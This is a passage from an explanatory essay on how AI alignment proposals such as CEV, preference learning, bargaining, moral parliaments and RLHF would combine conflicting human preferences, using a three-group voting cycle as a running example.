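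Yudkowsky wants the system to predict how people would develop in each other's company, since he thinks social influences contribute to niceness. Evidence from Deliberative Polls gives this some support, but in the polls that asked people to rank broad goals, only about a third of participants ended with rankings that fit a single line. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, is more doubtful, because groups can suffer from groupthink and favour their own members, and many of the best moral philosophers worked largely alone.

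Baum also points out that careful thought can lead people to unusual views. For example, the philosopher David Benatar concluded that it is wrong to have children, which implies that humanity should die out. If reflection leads different people to different extremes, their extrapolated rankings could conflict more than their present ones.

The result may also depend on chance. Yudkowsky uses "spread" to mean that a person's extrapolated wishes could turn out in several ways. If group 3 is equally likely to end up with C-A-B or C-B-A, depending on which arguments it hears first, there is a 50% chance of a cycle and a 50% chance that B wins every vote. A system that discovers this about group 3's psychology still can't determine which ranking to use.

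According to Arbital, reflection won't necessarily lead everyone to the same conclusions. Its main argument for CEV is that people can agree on a procedure before they know the result. Two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron can still agree to let an AI weigh the evidence. The comparison is imperfect because an electron has one mass, whereas there may be no single future that all three groups would choose. Arbital's second argument is that Alice can hardly persuade Carol and Dennis that only Alice's wishes should count, so including everyone is the natural thing to agree on.

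A commenter on the same page replies that several other rules seem just as natural, such as weighting people by their present influence, including everyone who has ever lived, or including future generations. The commenter adds that economic growth can satisfy people who just want happy, normal lives, but that preferences about the whole world almost always conflict, since satisfying any of them takes resources. That seems right about A, B and C, because no amount of wealth can make the Earth both mostly wild and mostly settled.

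### Learning preferences and adding them up

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who worked with Critch on the example of the robot and the cake, proposed a different design in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences. It starts out uncertain about what those preferences are and learns about them from what people do. This uncertainty gives it a reason to ask before acting and to let people switch it off.

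That is a good safeguard against misunderstanding people. But the three groups would still disagree even if the machine had learned all their rankings perfectly, and watching them for longer wouldn't change that. Asking permission doesn't help much either, because for any future the machine proposes, there is another that two thirds of people prefer.

When an objective covers many people, Russell leans towards adding up their utilities, as Harsanyi did, so the choice between B and C again depends on how much weight group 3 gets. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues note in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that Russell lists social choice among the difficulties of this approach.

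*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* argues that people with "spiky" utility functions, who care intensely about very few outcomes, would gain too much influence over a system that knows everyone's utility function, gives all of them the same variance and maximises the sum. Suppose there are 10,000 possible futures and each counts equally. Someone who wants exactly one of them, and is indifferent between the rest, gives that future a score 100 standard deviations above their average. Someone whose scores run evenly from worst to best never gives any future a score more than about 1.7 standard deviations above theirs. So the first person gives their favourite almost 60 times as much weight in the sum. This happens even if the system knows everyone's preferences perfectly, which is worrying if the person wants to hurt others.

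### Acting only where nearly everyone agrees

A more modest system could act only when a very large majority, say 90%, prefers the result to the present state. It would never move among A, B and C, because none of those moves has more than two-thirds support. It would repair the damaged wilderness if it could, because everyone prefers C to D.

The drawback, as with unanimous consent, is that the starting point determines the outcome of most questions. People who like the present state have no reason to negotiate, and people who want to block a change need only 10% of the population to oppose it.

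For a powerful system, doing nothing is also hard to define. Suppose the world is in C, but some companies have begun building the launch sites that would lead to A. If the system stays out of the dispute, it lets A happen, but if it stops the companies, it sides with groups 2 and 3, who prefer C to A. Yudkowsky's preference for prevention over action would favour stopping them, but group 1 could describe this as forcing C on everyone.

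Yudkowsky also imagines that humanity might choose a small set of background rules, simple enough for everybody to learn, and let people run their own lives within them. The AI would then have many fewer questions to decide. All three groups could probably agree on a rule against killing, but a rule about how much land people may clear would divide them in the same way the futures do.

An alternative to a collective procedure is to give each person their own wish. Yudkowsky thinks this might be a good eventual outcome but a bad starting point, because the programmers would have to decide how people's wishes interact, who counts as an individual, and what to do about infants, and no later majority could correct those decisions. A collective procedure could later hand control to individuals, but he thinks a system that started with individual control could not switch to a collective procedure.

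### Bargaining and moral parliaments

The groups could bargain over the three futures instead of voting on them. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to bargaining problems. For each possible agreement, we take each group's gain over what it would get if the talks failed, and multiply the gains together. The groups should choose the agreement with the largest product.

This avoids the problem of comparing utilities between groups. If we triple group 3's numbers, the product triples for every agreement, so the same one still wins. But now we have to decide what happens if the talks fail. Take the values from the discussion of utilities, where group 1 gives A, B and C 10, 9 and 0, group 2 gives them 0, 10 and 1, and group 3 gives them 5, 0 and 10. Suppose the groups can agree on any lottery over the three futures:

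| If the talks fail | What the groups agree on |
|---|---|
| Everyone gets something as bad as their worst future. | 9% chance of A, 60% of B, 31% of C |
| A random draw picks one group to decide. | One third each |
| The world stays in C. | C for certain |

In the second case, the groups have nothing to trade, because with these values any lottery that is better than equal chances for one group is worse for another. In the third case, group 3 already has its favourite and refuses every offer. So the cycle is gone, but whoever chooses what happens if the groups don't agree can largely determine the outcome.

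Bargaining works better when a good compromise is available, even one that does badly in votes. For example, the earlier compromise loses to A, B and C, but every group values it more than an equal chance of the three. If the deciding group would otherwise be picked at random, all three groups prefer to agree on that compromise.

Bostrom's parliamentary model applies a similar idea to someone who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory is represented by delegates who negotiate and vote in an imaginary parliament. Arbital suggests that CEV could treat people the same way. A minority that cares a great deal about one decision could use most of its influence on it. If a few people strongly oppose cruelty to animals and most others gain little from it, the few should win.

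Group 1 might behave like the majority in that example. It likes B almost as much as A, so it could support B in return for a favour from group 2. That requires a second decision on which group 2 can return the favour. The groups have more to trade if they negotiate about many parts of a world state, such as the pace of launches and the location of reserves, than if they must choose one of three complete futures. But deals between two groups can still cycle unless all three groups have to agree to them.

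The parliament can fail badly if the alternative to a deal is a random dictator. According to Arbital, Thomas Cederborg raised this objection, and Yudkowsky accepted it in a 2023 note. Suppose 1% of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else, and an ordinary person values heaven at 1 and hell at −100. Without a deal, that person has a 99% chance of heaven and a 1% chance of hell, for an average of −0.01, which is slightly worse than getting nothing. Everyone else would therefore give the 1% all the world's resources in return for a promise not to build hell. Yudkowsky considers this more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. The objection applies to any bargaining scheme in which people can gain by having terrible wishes.

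Arbital also suggests a check for the case where most of humanity turns out to want something monstrous. The people who helped build the system would get a single yes-or-no vote on humanity's extrapolated wishes, decided by their own extrapolated wishes. If the vote is no, the system tries again without the parts of people's wishes that show no concern for others. If the second vote is also no, the system shuts down. This could protect against cruelty, but it wouldn't settle a cycle among A, B and C unless the builders considered one of those futures horrible. It also gives the builders a power that nobody else has.

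### Who decides how to count?

Baum uses the three rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B to argue that society has no single view for an AI to discover. Designers who want an AI to follow society's values must first decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them. They can't leave these decisions to the AI, because it needs some answer to them before it can begin. Baum compares this to women's suffrage, which men voted to grant.

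The first decision alone can make the cycle appear or disappear. If designers count future generations, and their representatives mostly share group 3's ranking, group 3 could grow from a third of the total to more than half. C would then win every vote. If designers count AI systems, anyone who can copy an AI can add voters.

A system's objective can also depend on how it measures people's values. Baum cites a review of 41 studies that estimated how much less people value future gains and losses than present ones. The annual rates ranged from −6%, meaning that people value the future more than the present, to infinity, meaning that they don't value it at all. Some of this variation comes from what the studies asked about, but much of it seems to come from their methods. Depending on the method it relied on, a system might protect the wilderness for centuries or use it up.

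Baum accepts that strength of preference can break a cycle but notes that some people hold "protected" values, which they refuse to trade for anything. If group 3 would never accept the loss of the wilderness, and group 2 would never accept the risks of A, a system that adds up strengths of preference may have to add infinities with opposite signs. Limiting how strong a preference can count would avoid the infinities, but it would misrepresent both groups.

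These arguments, which rest on examples rather than proofs, show that designers can't avoid moral choices, but not that all the choices are equally arbitrary. For instance, every procedure that respects unanimous preferences ranks C above the damaged wilderness. Baum thinks the difficulties weaken the case for following society's views and strengthen the case for building in a chosen ethical theory, while admitting that such a theory faces many of the same questions.

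Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, draw a more hopeful conclusion. They argue that drawing on many people is fairer, makes it less likely that a system misses something important, and gives people more reason to accept the result. Developers already combine conflicting judgments in RLHF, often without noticing, so they should use what voting theorists know. Their own example shows how much is at stake. Of 23 voters, 4 have the ranking A-B-C, 4 have A-C-B, 9 have B-C-A, 4 have C-A-B and 2 have C-B-A. The majorities are cyclic, and three familiar rules each put a different option first:

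| Rule | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| Borda count | C-B-A |
| Instant-runoff voting | A-B-C |
| Ranked pairs | B-C-A |

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* is a position paper with no new theorems. Its example supports Baum as much as Conitzer and colleagues, because someone has to pick the rule. But that person can at least use social choice theory to learn each rule's weaknesses, such as the Borda count's sensitivity to near copies of an option.

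Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, agree with the earlier Baum (a different person). They write that replacing moral theory with people's combined preferences "merely relocates" the moral questions and can hide them inside a trained model. The implicit Borda count in RLHF supports their point about hidden choices. But Conitzer and colleagues also want developers to make the method of combining preferences explicit, so the two sides disagree less than it first appears.

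Formal results support narrower conclusions than people sometimes draw from them. Mishra applied Arrow's theorem to RLHF in 2023, as Conitzer and colleagues mention. The theorem doesn't show that democratic methods of training AI must fail, since many methods remain available if independence is given up. Peter Eckersley argued in 2018 that a powerful AI should not have a single exact utility function. He drew on other impossibility theorems, which prove that certain attractive moral principles conflict when comparing populations of different sizes. Whether an AI should therefore have an uncertain or incomplete objective is a separate judgment, and an incomplete objective leaves open what the system does when it can't rank its options.

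### Shared rules instead of a shared objective

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want many AI systems instead of one powerful system that serves humanity's combined preferences. Each system would follow standards suited to its role, such as general-purpose assistant, and the people affected would negotiate these standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that combined preferences may not track what is good for people, that nobody could compute the best way to satisfy them, and that people would have reason to misreport them.

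*Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) illustrates the idea with hospitals. Nurses may focus on caring for the whole patient and doctors on diagnosis and treatment, but both follow the same principles of medical ethics. If a developer averaged the two groups' preferences, the result might suit neither job.

People can agree on an assistant's role much more easily than on a future. For example, an assistant could follow the rule that when a user asks which future humanity should aim for, it describes A, B and C fairly and explains who prefers which. Members of all three groups might accept this rule, although each would rather have the assistant argue for their own side. Everyone would then rank the rule second, so it would win a majority vote against a rule that favours any one future.

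The cycle can return, however, if people choose rules for their consequences. Suppose an AI plans the use of land, and three possible rules for it would lead to A, B and C respectively. People who can predict this will rank the rules as they rank the futures. Halpern and colleagues make a similar point about constitutional AI, in which a model learns to follow written principles. The constitution is itself made by combining people's preferences, and someone still has to decide what to do when its principles conflict.

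Negotiation may still do better than voting, because people can give reasons, look for new options and make agreements that cover several issues. But if everyone must agree, the status quo has an advantage again. Li is also concerned that the quality of the result may depend on people's institutions for discussing and communicating their values. Communities with fewer resources could end up with rules that suit them less well.

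Separate systems for separate groups would avoid some disputes. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group of diners who go to different restaurants instead of forcing a minority to eat somewhere it dislikes. They also warn that separate systems can divide people unnecessarily, that some decisions have to apply to a whole country, and that systems with different goals may come into conflict.

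That last drawback is serious for the three groups. An AI working for group 1 would try to acquire launch sites and raw materials, while an AI working for group 3 would try to keep the same places untouched. The outcome of their competition or cooperation is also a world state, and if nobody has chosen it, it depends on which system is stronger. So the groups would need common rules about land and force, which are the matters they disagree on most. Separate systems are more useful for the many questions on which one group's choice hardly affects the others.

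### Attempts to ask the public

AI developers have started to ask the public how their systems should behave. In 2025, OpenAI had about a thousand people from a range of countries rank responses to difficult prompts, and compared their views with the company's written rules for its models. OpenAI itself made the final decision about which differences called for a change, so a cycle in the rankings wouldn't have stopped the process.

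The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in 2024, uses a voting rule to find a statement of a group's common ground on a political question. A language model writes several candidate statements, another model predicts how each member would rank them, and Schulze's method picks a winner. The members can then criticise the winner, and the machine revises it. If the only statements were recommendations of A, B and C, and the three groups had equal numbers of members, Schulze's method would give a three-way tie. But the machine can write new statements, so it may find one that beats all three. It is easier to find a statement people like than a future they like, because a vague statement can hide a disagreement that someone will later have to settle.

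Conitzer and colleagues propose something similar for chatbots. When a user sends a prompt, the system would generate many responses, predict how a representative set of people would rate each one, and give the user the winner. It could also present several winners as a list. A list would work well for a question about A, B and C, but not for a superintelligence that has to act.

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about a thousand Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They looked for principles with support across groups that otherwise voted differently, and used the results to train a model. Participants voted for or against each proposal separately, so the proposals can't beat one another in a cycle. With the three groups, though, a proposal to aim for any one of the futures would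 probably fail, because a third of the participants consider that future the worst. The constitution would then give no guidance on which future to aim for.

These exercises dealt with how a chatbot should respond or what a group could say together, and none asked people to rank complete futures. On those questions, the organisers could leave out a contested proposal, look for better wording or make the decision themselves.
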